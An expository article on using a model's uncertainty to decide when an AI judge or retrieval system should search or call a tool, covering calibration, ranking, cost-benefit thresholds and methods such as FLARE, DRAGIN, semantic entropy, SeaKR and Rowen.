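# Uncertainty as a trigger for retrieval and tool calls, and whether it can tell an AI judge when to verify

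## What an AI judge decides when it decides whether to check

A large language model can answer a question from its parametric knowledge, which is whatever it can produce from its trained weights without looking anything up. It can also fetch something first, such as a web page, a passage from a document store or the output of a short program. Fetching takes time and money and sometimes returns misleading material, so some developers have built systems that fetch only when the model seems unsure. The signal of uncertainty and the rule for acting on it are together called a trigger. An AI judge, meaning a model that decides whether another model's answer is right, could use the same kind of trigger to decide when to check.

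An AI judge is a language model that gives a verdict on another model's output. The verdict may be a plain "right" or "wrong", a score on a scale, a preference between two answers or a written critique. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use these verdicts to compare models, to supply the reward signal when they train new ones and to filter machine-written training data. A judge's mistakes therefore affect whatever developers build on its verdicts. Right-or-wrong verdicts matter most for triggering retrieval or tool calls, because a judge can look up facts. A search does little to help a judge choose the warmer of two condolence letters, though a preference between two history answers may depend on a single date that the judge can check.

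You et al. write the simplest kind of judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the output under judgment, C is the material that comes with it (such as a grading rubric or a reference answer) and ŷ is the verdict. The judge has only x, C and what its weights already hold. It has no access to the state of the world outside the text, such as whether a program runs or whether a file was really saved. It may also lack a fact that neither C nor its weights contain, such as the dosage in the current prescribing information. A check is a retrieval, search, calculation or program run that supplies one of these missing kinds of information to test a claim before the verdict.

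### What judges use tools for today

You et al. classified by hand the tools of 34 judges from the research literature and counted 60 uses of a tool type. Running code was the most common with 17, followed by web search with 13, search in a fixed collection or data table with 8, vision models with 7, and solvers, including calculators and theorem provers, with 5. Image editing, command-line access, control of a graphical interface and translation made up the other ten. The sample consists of published research systems, so it reflects what researchers build and is weak evidence about the judges that companies run every day.

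In an earlier survey, published in January under the same title, the same team (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) sorted the tools by purpose. Some judges use tools to collect evidence. CodeVisionary, which judges computer code, runs the program, applies unit tests and takes screenshots to see what the code does. Other judges use tools to test correctness directly. HERMES translates steps of a mathematical argument into a formal language and passes them to a theorem prover, and VerifiAgent can call a search engine, a Python interpreter or a prover.

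Judges also differ in how they decide to call a tool. Some follow a fixed rule that sends every arithmetic answer to the interpreter and every factual one to search. Others choose the next call based on the result of the last, or run new tests on what they are judging. The pattern closest to an uncertainty trigger is what You and colleagues call evidence-triggered selection, where the judge reasons from the prompt by default and searches only if its case so far lacks support. This still depends on how much evidence the judge has, not how sure it is, and a judge can be very sure with no evidence at all. The survey warns that signals such as agreement among judges or sufficient evidence do not by themselves establish calibrated confidence.

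Having tools does not reliably make a judge better. You et al. compared five judges that use tools or several cooperating checkers with three that only reason at length. On JudgeBench, which has 620 answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, the best of the five scored 66.7% and the best pure reasoner 67.7%. On another benchmark, RM-Bench, the same tool-using judge led by about ten points, while the other four scored below all three reasoners. The comparison is a weak test of looking things up, because the judges use different underlying models and many of the answer pairs can be settled by reasoning alone, but it does show that adding tools or checkers does not always help.

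### Never, always, or when a trigger fires

A judge with tools can follow one of three policies. It can rely on parametric knowledge and never check. It can check every time, like the judge in *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025), which runs a fixed number of search rounds for each answer, summarises what it finds and notes what is still missing before giving its verdict. Or it can check only when a trigger fires. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), the judge first decides from memory, and the system searches the web only if the judge's uncertainty is above a threshold.

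Cost is the most obvious reason to check selectively. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had judges decide whether people recorded working at a computer had fulfilled a written instruction. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, working with tools, made about 19 tool calls and cost about $0.40 per recording, or about $550 for all 1,373 recordings. Checking also adds delay, since a second search often depends on the result of the first. This delay matters most in a training run that waits for the judge's verdict before each update.

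Checks can also make verdicts worse. In the same experiments by Lù and colleagues, tools raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and on bad recordings) from 68.6% to 80.9% but lowered that of Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model, from 77.6% to 70.4%. The tool-using versions also received the recordings in a different form, so the tools may not fully explain either change.

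Part of the problem is that a search can return irrelevant or deceptive evidence. *CaseFacts* (2026), a benchmark for checking legal claims, found that unrestricted web search returned loosely related court cases. Verdict accuracy hardly changed, but the combined score for evidence and verdict fell. Deliberate deception does far more damage. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), models that read fabricated evidence for false claims lost between 43.8% and 82.5% of their accuracy in the hardest setting. The experimenters wrote that evidence to deceive, so an ordinary search should do less harm, but a judge searching the open web may still find deceptive evidence.

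A fact-checker can also reach the wrong verdict when it has good evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) analyzed the 62 errors a fact-checker made on claims for which reference evidence existed. In 56 of them, the system had the complete evidence, so more searching could not have corrected the verdict.

An uncertainty trigger saves money by skipping the verdicts in which the judge is confident, so confident errors go unchecked. Badshah and colleagues call such failures silent, because nothing in the judge's output marks the verdict as unreliable. In an example from their earlier work, a model was asked who sings the theme song of the television show *Half & Half* and answered "Erica Campbell". Judges without search accepted the answer, but their always-searching judge found sources that named Melonie Daniels and rejected it. A judge with a trigger would have caught the mistake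 only if it had been unsure.

### Need, checkability and stakes

Whether a check is worth making depends on at least three things, and everyday claims pull them apart.

A judge that learned a library's opening hours two years ago may misjudge the claim "the library is open until eight tonight", and checking the library's website would correct the error. Need means that the model would fail on an item without a check, so this claim has high need.

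An AI judge can't tell whether "the neighbour's dog barked at three this morning" is true, and a search would cost money and return irrelevant pages. The claim lacks checkability, which is how far the available tools can settle whether a claim is true.

Claims differ in their stakes, the loss that a wrong verdict would cause. A judge might be 95% sure that two medicines are safe to take together and 95% sure who sang a theme song. The chance of error is the same in both cases, but most people would want the judge to look up the medicines.

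Uncertainty bears directly on need, but only if the judge is unsure where it is wrong. It has no obvious link to stakes. High uncertainty may even be a sign that a claim can't be checked, because a judge is naturally unsure about claims nobody can verify. A single uncertainty score also mixes conditions that call for different responses. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) separates uncertainty due to missing knowledge, where retrieval can help, from uncertainty due to an ambiguous request, where the judge should ask what the person meant. This leaves the question of whether uncertainty can stand in for need, checkability and stakes together, or whether a judge has to estimate some of them separately. Decision theory supplies a formula that combines the three.

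### Confidence, calibration and ranking

Confidence is a model's estimate of how likely its current answer or verdict is to be right, and uncertainty is the opposite. The model may output this estimate in words or numbers, or a program may compute it from the model's internal probabilities. A judge's confidence is in its verdict, not in the claim being judged, so a judge that is 95% sure a claim is false has high confidence.

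A judge is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Lin and colleagues write perfect calibration as Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p, where c is the reported confidence and Y = 1 means the verdict is right.

The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one groups verdicts of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose judge A gives ten verdicts, five with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.6. Four of the first five are right (an accuracy of 0.8), as are two of the other five (0.4). The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, and each group holds half the verdicts, so the error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

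A low calibration error does not make confidence useful. Judge B also gets six of ten verdicts right and reports 0.6 every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to identify the four wrong verdicts. B lacks ranking, the ability to give wrong verdicts lower confidence than right ones. Researchers usually measure ranking by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

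Judge C is the reverse of B. It reports 0.99 for its six right verdicts and 0.95 for its four wrong ones.

| Judge | Confidence reported | Right verdicts | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 five times, 0.6 five times | 4 of 5, 2 of 5 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.6 ten times | 6 of 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.99 six times, 0.95 four times | 6 of 6, 0 of 4 | 0.39 | 1 |

C is extremely overconfident, but a trigger could still use its scores perfectly, since checking every verdict below 0.97 sends all four errors to search and no correct verdicts. With A, a cutoff of 0.8 sends five verdicts to search, three of them wrong, and misses one confident error. With B, any cutoff checks either every verdict or none.

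A trigger therefore needs good ranking when someone can set the cutoff using past cases with known answers, or when the budget allows a fixed number of checks and the least confident verdicts are checked first. Calibration matters when the cutoff is calculated, as in "check whenever the chance of error exceeds 5%". Under that rule, C would leave its four wrong verdicts unchecked, because it puts their chance of error at exactly 5%.

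The calibration figure deserves some caution because, as Lin and colleagues point out, it depends on how one draws the groups, and that choice can change how methods rank in a comparison. Putting C's two confidence levels into one group lowers its error from 0.39 to 0.37 with no change in the judge.

### Coverage and abstention

A judge can abstain, which means it withholds its verdict and leaves the case to someone else, often a human reviewer. Coverage is the share of items on which it does give a verdict. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses coverage and the error rate on decided cases to describe any system that can abstain. Either number is easy to improve if the other is ignored. If judge A abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.8, its error rate falls from 40% to 20%, but its coverage falls from 100% to 50%.

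Abstention and checking compete for the same cases, the ones in which the judge is unsure. Badshah and colleagues put the check first. Their rule has two thresholds, t₁ and t₂, and two uncertainty scores, U₁ before the search and U₂ after it:

- if U₁ ≤ t₁, the judge gives its verdict from memory;
- if U₁ > t₁, it searches and judges again, and gives the new verdict if U₂ ≤ t₂;
- otherwise it abstains.

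The second threshold matters because in 14% to 29% of cases the judge was less sure after the search than before it. A fixed rule also avoids relying on the model to abstain on its own. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* reviews earlier studies which found that large models tend to answer wrongly instead of abstaining when they have too little material to go on.

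## When a check is worth its cost: the theory

A check is worth making when the loss that a judge can expect it to prevent is greater than its cost. Four quantities turn this into a rule:

- u is the chance that the verdict is wrong if the judge doesn't check;
- e is the chance that the verdict is wrong after the check;
- L is the loss from a wrong verdict;
- c is the cost of the check, in the same units as L.

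Without a check, the expected loss is uL. With a check it is eL + c, since the judge pays c whether or not the check helps. The judge should therefore check when uL > eL + c, or

L(u − e) > c.

Dividing by L and moving e to the other side gives a threshold on uncertainty:

u > e + c/L.

This rule includes need as u, the chance that the judge needs the check; checkability as e, which is low when checkability is good; and stakes as L. A trigger with a fixed cutoff compares u with the same number for every claim, but the right cutoff rises when the available tools are poor, because e is then high, and falls when a mistake would be serious, because c/L is then small.

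### Four claims, four thresholds

The figures in this example are fictitious, and every check costs 1.

| Claim | u | e | L | Threshold, e + c/L | Net gain from checking, L(u − e) − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure date | 0.40 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.25 | +0.75 |
| Drug dose | 0.05 | 0.01 | 200 | 0.015 | +7 |
| Contested interpretation | 0.45 | 0.44 | 50 | 0.46 | −0.5 |
| Simple sum | 0.02 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.21 | −0.95 |

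The judge should check only the date and the dose, for a total gain of 7.75. No cutoff on u produces this choice, because the contested interpretation is the most uncertain of the four claims, so any cutoff low enough to include the dose also includes it. With a plausible cutoff of 0.30, the judge searches for the interpretation and the date and gains only 0.25. In this example, a judge that has no trigger and checks all four claims does far better, gaining 6.3.

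With a very low cutoff, between 0.02 and 0.05, the judge skips only the sum and gains 7.25. That is close to the best possible result, but it depends on the mix of claims. If the judge met twenty contested interpretations for every drug dose, the same cutoff would lose 2.25, while the rule would still gain 7.75.

Few people could put a number on the loss from every wrong verdict, but the rule also works with the ratio of that loss to the cost of the check. A check is worthwhile when L/c is greater than 1/(u − e), so the dose is worth checking if a wrong verdict would be more than 25 times as bad as the check. The threshold is about 3 for the date and 100 for the interpretation. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) recommends a similar approach to doctors. Its example is a patient who has bacteria in her urine, no symptoms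 and a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat her would be at least about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly, and a doctor can often judge whether it would be without putting a number on either mistake.

### The value of information

The checking rule applies the value of information, a concept that decision theorists usually trace to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. Information has value only if it can change what someone does. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* applies this to clinics in rural Burkina Faso, where a child's fever may justify treatment without a test. A rapid test is worth doing only if its result could change the decision to treat.

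Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, derive the same inequality for a language model that can answer from memory or call a tool. The model should call the tool only if doing so raises its chance of a correct answer by more than (λ/R) × ΔC, where ΔC is the extra cost, R is the reward for a correct answer and λ is the weight given to cost. This increase is u − e, so replacing R with L and λΔC with c gives the checking rule.

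Zeng and colleagues use the condition to explain why models call tools too often. Developers commonly reward models only for correct answers, which sets λ to zero and makes a call worth making however slightly it raises accuracy. Models may also underestimate their own knowledge, which puts u too high, or overestimate how reliable their tools are, which puts e too low. Either mistake makes a check look more valuable than it is. A judge trained in the same way would presumably share these biases.

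The obscure date shows that the whole benefit of a check comes from changing the verdict. Suppose the judge gives an answer a 0.6 probability of being right and accepts it, so u = 0.40. It then consults a source that is reliable 95% of the time. With probability 0.59 the source confirms the answer, and the chance that the answer is wrong falls to about 3%. With probability 0.41 the source contradicts it, and the chance that it is wrong rises to about 93%. If the judge accepts the answer in both cases, its average chance of error is still 0.40. If it rejects the answer after a contradiction, the average falls to 0.05, which is the e in the table. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that new evidence leaves the expected loss of a fixed action unchanged, so a program that scored checks by how far they reduce the risk of that action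 would never check anything.

Suppose instead that the judge starts out 98% sure. A contradiction from the same source lowers its confidence to about 72%, so it should still keep its verdict. The search has no value because it can change the judge's uncertainty a good deal but cannot change the verdict. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) shows that choosing whichever step removes the most uncertainty can capture an arbitrarily small fraction of the value that the best step offers.

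Tuisov also proves that a free check never has negative expected value for an ideal reasoner, who can always ignore the result. The experiments with fabricated evidence in *The Facade of Truth* showed that language models are not ideal reasoners. If the judge that is 98% sure always deferred to the source that is 95% reliable, the search would raise its error rate from 2% to 5%.

The formula can also account for checks that introduce errors. Let r be the chance that a check corrects a wrong verdict and h the chance that it makes a right one wrong. Then u − e = ru − h(1 − u). With r = 0.8 and h = 0.05, this is negative whenever u is below about 0.06, so even checks that took no time or money would do more harm than good on the verdicts least likely to be wrong. Some tools in use introduce almost as many errors as they correct. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, found that 11.8%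 of an image-reading agent's tool calls turned a wrong answer into a right one and 9.9% turned a right answer into a wrong one.

### Need is a ceiling on benefit

Since e can't be negative, u − e can't be more than u, so no check is worth more than uL. For the simple sum this ceiling is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1, so a check that costs 1 isn't worth running even if the tool is perfect. A judge can rule out such checks from its uncertainty and the stakes, without knowing anything about the tool.

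A check can have a high ceiling and still bring little benefit. The ceiling for the contested interpretation is 22.5, but the check reduces the expected loss by only 0.5, because the judge is almost as likely to be wrong afterwards. The fact-checker described earlier was in a similar position, since it made most of its errors when it had complete evidence. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models a version of this problem mathematically for a chain of AI steps. In the model, a check catches only the errors inherited from earlier steps, so even a perfect check has limited value when most errors arise in the current step.

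The same work compares weaker and stronger checks by the stronger one's added benefit and added cost, and that comparison applies here too. A stronger check is worth using only if L times the further drop in e exceeds its extra cost. Suppose a deeper search would lower e for the obscure date from 0.05 to 0.01 and cost 2 more than the ordinary search. It would prevent only 0.2 more in expected loss, so the judge should use the ordinary search.

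In practice, e is harder to know than u. A judge can report its uncertainty before it searches, but e describes what would happen after the search. Liu and colleagues point out that an agent's log records either a call or a skip at any given moment, never both. According to *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), need depends only on the model and the task, while the benefit of a call also depends on the tool. Someone therefore has to estimate e from past cases with known answers, and estimate it again when the tool changes. This may be why so many triggers use u alone.

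### When one kind of mistake is worse

So far L has been the same whichever way the verdict is wrong, but for many judges it depends on the type of error. For example, a judge that screens medical answers does more damage by accepting a wrong answer than by rejecting a right one.

Let p be the judge's probability that the answer is right, and suppose the loss is 20 for accepting a wrong answer and 4 for rejecting a right one. The expected loss is then 20(1 − p) for accepting and 4p for rejecting. The two are equal at p = 20/(20 + 4), or about 0.83, so a judge that can't check should accept only above that point. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses the same formula, the loss from acting wrongly divided by the sum of the two losses. Nixon and colleagues credit the medical version to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, who published it almost fifty years ago.

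A check adds a third option. If it costs 1 and always shows whether the answer is correct, the judge should choose the option with the lowest expected cost, which is 20(1 − p) for accepting, 4p for rejecting and 1 for checking. It should therefore reject without a check when p is below 0.25, accept without a check when p is above 0.95, and check in between. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best policy always has two thresholds like these, provided that the judge's score is calibrated and the check's result is taken as ground truth. Doctors use a similar pair. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that when a test is available, the single threshold for starting treatment splits into a testing threshold and a test-treatment threshold.

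With unequal losses, the most uncertain answers are no longer the most worth checking. At p = 0.5, the judge can't tell whether the answer is right, but it can reject it at an expected loss of 2, so a check saves 1 after its cost. At p = 0.83, the judge is fairly sure the answer is right, but accepting and rejecting both have an expected loss of about 3.3, so a check saves 2.3 after its cost. A trigger that starts with the answers closest to fifty-fifty would check the first answer before the second, even though checking the second saves more.

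The analysis by Wang and colleagues implies that, if a judge may abstain, an imperfect check stops being useful at very high stakes. They consider an AI agent that is about to act on a fact in its memory, such as a customer's address. Suppose that the fact has a 10% chance of being wrong, that a check costs 1 and is right 90% of the time, and that abstaining costs 5. By their formulas, the agent should act without checking if a mistake would cost less than about 21, and check if it would cost between 21 and 310. Above 310 it should abstain without checking, because even a confirmed fact would have a 1.2% chance of being wrong, which is too high for the check to be worthwhile. So the rule that higher stakes always favour a useful check holds only when the judge has to give a verdict.

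### Many claims and a limited budget

A judge often has to give one verdict on an answer with dozens of claims when it can check only some of them. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much evidence a clean result provides that the answer is reliable, meaning free of false claims. They assume that the answer has an even chance of being reliable and otherwise contains a fixed number of false claims, two in the case below. They also assume that the verifier checks claims at random and makes no mistakes.

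If an unreliable answer has n claims and the verifier checks b of them, the chance of missing both false claims is

q = (n − b)(n − b − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

By Bayes' rule, an answer that passes is reliable with probability 1/(1 + q). Five checks on an answer with 10 claims give q = 0.22 and a reliability of 0.82. Five checks on an answer with 80 claims give q = 0.88 and a reliability of 0.53, barely above the 0.5 it had before any check. To reach a reliability of 0.8, the verifier must check 5 of the 10 claims in the shorter answer and 40 of the 80 in the longer one. To reach 0.9, it must check 7 of the 10 and 53 of the 80.

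How reliable an answer must be depends on the stakes. Bańka and Chudziak show that accepting an answer is justified when its reliability is at least L/(V + L), where V is the value of accepting a reliable answer and L is the loss from accepting an unreliable one. The threshold is therefore 0.8 when the loss is four times the value, and 0.9 when it is nine times the value.

The steep rise in the number of checks depends on assuming that a longer answer contains no more errors than a short one. When Bańka and Chudziak instead made a fifth of the claims false at every length, reliability after five checks fell only from 0.82 at 10 claims to 0.76 at 80. These numbers are also for claims picked at random for checking. A judge with some idea of which claims were weak could find the errors with fewer checks, so uncertainty could help.

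How much it helps depends on the judge's goal. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) proves that checking the B records with the highest scores gives the largest expected number of hits from B checks. *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification* (2026) also evaluates policies by hit rate, the share of checks that uncover an error. If hits are the goal, ranking claims by u is right. In the four-claim example with two checks available, ranking by u selects the interpretation and the date, which together have 0.85 expected errors and give a gain of 0.25. Ranking by L(u − e) selects the dose and the date, which have only 0.45 expected errors but give a gain of 7.75.

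Ranking by L(u − e) assumes that all checks cost the same. When costs differ, expected benefit per unit of cost is a better guide. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Scores Are Not Decisions* that no rule based only on value scores can always make the right choice, since a tool with a slightly lower score may cost far less. Tuisov notes that ranking by benefit per unit of cost can also fail under a hard budget limit. With a budget of 3, a judge would choose a check that saves 3 and costs 1 over one that saves 6 and costs 3, leaving too little budget for the better check.

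*Which reported inputs govern molecular docking reproducibility?* (2026) proposes combining these factors into a single priority score for deciding which published chemistry simulations to rerun. The score multiplies relevance, feasibility and a cost adjustment by a weighted sum of impact (45%), uncertainty (30%) and risk (25%). The weights are provisional, and the paper does not use the score to rank anything. The score also departs from the checking rule because it adds uncertainty to impact. A very uncertain claim therefore gets a good part of the maximum score even if a mistake about it would do no harm, whereas the rule would give it zero.

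### When uncertainty alone is enough

A single cutoff on u is optimal if e + c/L is the same for every claim. This holds for a judge that grades trivia answers against a good encyclopedia, where every mistake matters equally and the encyclopedia is about as reliable on one question as on another. If stakes differ only between known groups of claims, it is optimal to use a separate cutoff for each group, such as 0.015 for drug doses and 0.25 for dates.

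The condition on the tool can be somewhat weaker. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) studies systems in which a small model answers first and passes some items to a larger model, which serves as the check. If all errors count equally, a trigger based only on the small model's confidence does as well as any possible rule when ranking items by u gives the same order as ranking them by u − e. This is true if e is constant, and also if the check always halves the chance of error.

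Jitkrittum and colleagues also identify cases where this fails. If the larger model is a specialist, the small model's uncertainty will trigger handoffs on many items outside that specialty, where the larger model may do worse than the small one. If some of the reference answers are wrong at random, both models score at chance on those items, so calling the larger model can't help. For an AI judge, the first case resembles consulting a legal database about chemistry, and the second resembles the contested interpretation.

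The judge's confidence must also be accurate enough to compare with the cutoff. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026), a model retrieves when its chance of a right answer after retrieval, discounted for the cost, is at least its chance of a right answer now. The method uses one estimate of accuracy after retrieval for all questions, so the decision depends only on the model's confidence. The model's stated confidence was far from its actual accuracy, with an expected calibration error of 0.618 on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known facts. Fitting a curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy on other questions reduced the error to 0.029. But such a curve never ranks a less confident verdict above a more confident one, so it can't fix a judge that is more confident in its wrong verdicts than in its right ones.

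Poor ranking of this kind can make a trigger worse than checking at random. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) uses a mathematical model, with no real language models, in which nine AI workers vote on a verdict and a checker that errs 2% of the time reviews the closest votes. Each worker normally errs 20% of the time, but in a tenth of cases all of them rely on the same bad evidence. If the bad evidence raises each worker's error rate to 80%, reviewing close votes leaves 7.93% of verdicts wrong, against 9.06% for the same number of random checks.

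If the bad evidence raises workers' error rate to 90%, random checks now do better than reviewing close votes, leaving 9.41% of verdicts wrong rather than 9.98%. Nine misled workers agree unanimously on the wrong verdict 39% of the time, while nine ordinary workers agree unanimously on the right one only 13% of the time, so about a quarter of all unanimous verdicts are wrong. Checking cases in order of expected benefit puts the unanimous ones first and lowers the share of wrong verdicts to 6.73%.

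## Triggers read from the model's own probabilities and answers

The checking rule requires an estimate, for every claim, of u, the chance that a verdict is wrong without a check. Self-RAG trains a model to emit a reflection token when it needs a passage, but many triggers need no special training. They use how well known the subject is, the probabilities the model computes as it writes, or how much several answers to the same question differ. Researchers developed nearly all of these triggers for models that answer questions, so the evidence is about answers rather than verdicts.

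### Popularity

An early trigger depends only on how popular the subject of the question is, not on the model's output. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions such as who directed a given film, and measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Without retrieval, GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects.

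Giving GPT-3 a retrieved Wikipedia passage corrected its answer on 17% of the questions and made a right answer wrong on 10%. In that 10%, the passage contained the answer only 14% of the time, compared with 42% across all questions. Mallen and colleagues therefore retrieved only when the popularity of the question's subject was below a threshold, which they set separately for each type of question using examples with known answers. Their best version got 46.5% right, 5.3 points more than any policy that treated all questions alike.

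This trigger relies on how well known a subject is, but a model may not know an obscure fact about a famous subject. For example, it may know where a president was born but not who taught the president to read. Popularity also predicted little for questions about which country something is in, perhaps because models can often guess the country from the name. But unlike any signal taken from the model, popularity can flag a confident mistake about an obscure subject.

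### FLARE and doubtful words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built a trigger called FLARE on these probabilities. It works one sentence at a time:

1. The model drafts the next sentence from memory.
2. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, the sentence stands.
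3. If any token falls below θ, the system runs a search and the model writes the sentence again with the results in front of it.

With θ = 0 the system never searches, and with θ = 1 it searches for every sentence.

Suppose the model drafts "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", an error that Jiang and colleagues use as an example. Say that "Pennsylvania" has a probability of 0.3 and every other token at least 0.8. With θ = 0.5, the low probability of "Pennsylvania" triggers a search. Searching for the whole sentence might return pages about the wrong university, so FLARE either removes the low-probability tokens from the query or searches with a question about them, such as which university Biden attended. The results show that he attended the University of Delaware, and the model corrects the sentence.

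Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE with a GPT-3.5 model on 2WikiMultihopQA, where each question combines facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The model got 28.2% of answers exactly right without searching, 39.4% with one search before it started writing, and 51.0% with FLARE. Accuracy stopped rising once FLARE searched for about 60% of sentences. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water, accuracy fell once FLARE searched for more than half of sentences.

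FLARE's main weakness is that it treats doubt about wording as doubt about fact. If "attended", "studied at" and "went to" are equally likely, the first word of each might get a probability of about a third. The sentence then triggers a search even if the model gives the university's name a probability near 1. Long sentences also trigger more searches, because one low-probability token is enough. If each token had an independent 2% chance of falling below θ, a sentence of 10 tokens would trigger a search 18% of the time and one of 40 tokens 55% of the time. FLARE also misses some errors, because a false name with a probability of 0.95 doesn't trigger a search.

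### DRAGIN and the words that matter

Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, tried to filter out doubts that don't matter. Their system gives each token a score and searches when any score exceeds a threshold:

score = H × a × s

- H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for that position, −Σ p log p. It is 0 when one token is certain, 0.69 when two are equally likely and 2.30 when ten are.
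- a is the largest attention weight that any later token gives to this one, a measure of how much the following text depends on it.
- s is 0 for very common words such as "the" and 1 for all others.

A choice between "a" and "the" can no longer trigger a search, because both are on the list of common words. The list doesn't include "attended" or "studied", so a choice between those can still trigger one, although a low attention weight may keep its score low.

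To isolate the effect of timing, Su and colleagues tested several triggers on IIRC, a reading comprehension dataset, using the same method of writing queries for each. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered 18.7% of questions exactly right with DRAGIN's timing, 17.1% when it searched at every sentence, and 12.8% with FLARE's timing. It did slightly better, at 19.6%, with no trigger and a single search before it started writing.

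The way the query was written mattered more than the exact threshold. Su and colleagues kept DRAGIN's search timing fixed and tested five ways of writing the query on HotpotQA, another set of questions that combine several facts. Accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 31.4%. When they moved the threshold from 0.3 to 1, accuracy varied only between 29.3% and 30.4%. So a system can score well because it searches for the right thing, even if it is bad at judging when to search.

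### Semantic entropy

A more direct way to separate wording from fact is to ask the same question several times and compare what the answers mean. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) samples several answers from the model, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups. A small language model decides whether two answers belong together by checking whether each implies the other in the context of the question. It agreed with human labels on 92.7% of the pairs from one question set and 95.5% from another.

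Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the method with possible answers to "What is the capital of France?":

| Answers and their probabilities | Entropy over wordings | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" 0.5, "Rome" 0.4, "London" 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4, "London" 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

An ordinary entropy score is the same in both rows, although the model in the second row gives 90% of its probability to Paris.

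Semantic entropy still doesn't distinguish ignorance from ambiguity. Jiang and colleagues mention the question of where the Philadelphia Eagles play their home games, which could be asking for a city, a sports complex or a stadium. A model that knows all three may spread its answers among them, which produces high entropy.

Semantic entropy also misses errors that the model makes every time. If a model has learned a wrong date and repeats it in every sample, its semantic entropy is zero. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) shows that semantic entropy captures only the spread of answers under one given model, not the uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge. Measuring that uncertainty would require finding how the answer varies across other models that fit the training data about as well, which is very hard with billions of parameters.

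### SeaKR and the model's internal states

*SeaKR* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) compares the model's internal states instead of its words. It samples 20 continuations and records the vector that a middle layer computes at the end of each. It takes the determinant of the matrix of inner products between these vectors, which is small when the vectors are alike and large when they point in different directions. For two vectors of length one, the determinant is 1 minus the square of their cosine, so a cosine of 0.9 gives 0.19 and a cosine of 0.1 gives 0.99.

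One test question was whether Alejandro Jodorowsky or Philip Saville lived longer. The model drafted a birth date of 7 July 1929 for Jodorowsky, and its uncertainty score of −4.4 was above the threshold of −6, so SeaKR searched. It then used the same score to pick the retrieved passage that left the model least uncertain. That passage gave the correct date, 17 February 1929, while the search engine's top result was about the funding of a film. This rule works well with Wikipedia, but on the open web it might favour persuasive fabricated evidence.

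The trigger contributed little in most of Yao and colleagues' tests. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. When SeaKR searched at every step instead of only when uncertain, F1 fell from 37.8 to 35.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA, but by only 0.5 on HotpotQA and 0.3 on Natural Questions. Replacing the internal-state score with ordinary length-adjusted entropy lowered F1 by between 0.6 and 1.8 points. SeaKR also needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with most commercial models.

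### Rowen and disagreement between languages

*Retrieve Only When It Needs* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2024) presents Rowen, a system that decides when to search by checking for disagreement across languages and models. Comparing a model's answers only with each other misses errors that it repeats for every version of a question. Rowen writes six paraphrases of the question, translates them into Chinese and checks whether the English and Chinese answers agree. If four of the six pairs match, the agreement score is 0.67. It computes a similar score against a second model and searches if the weighted sum of the two scores is below a threshold.

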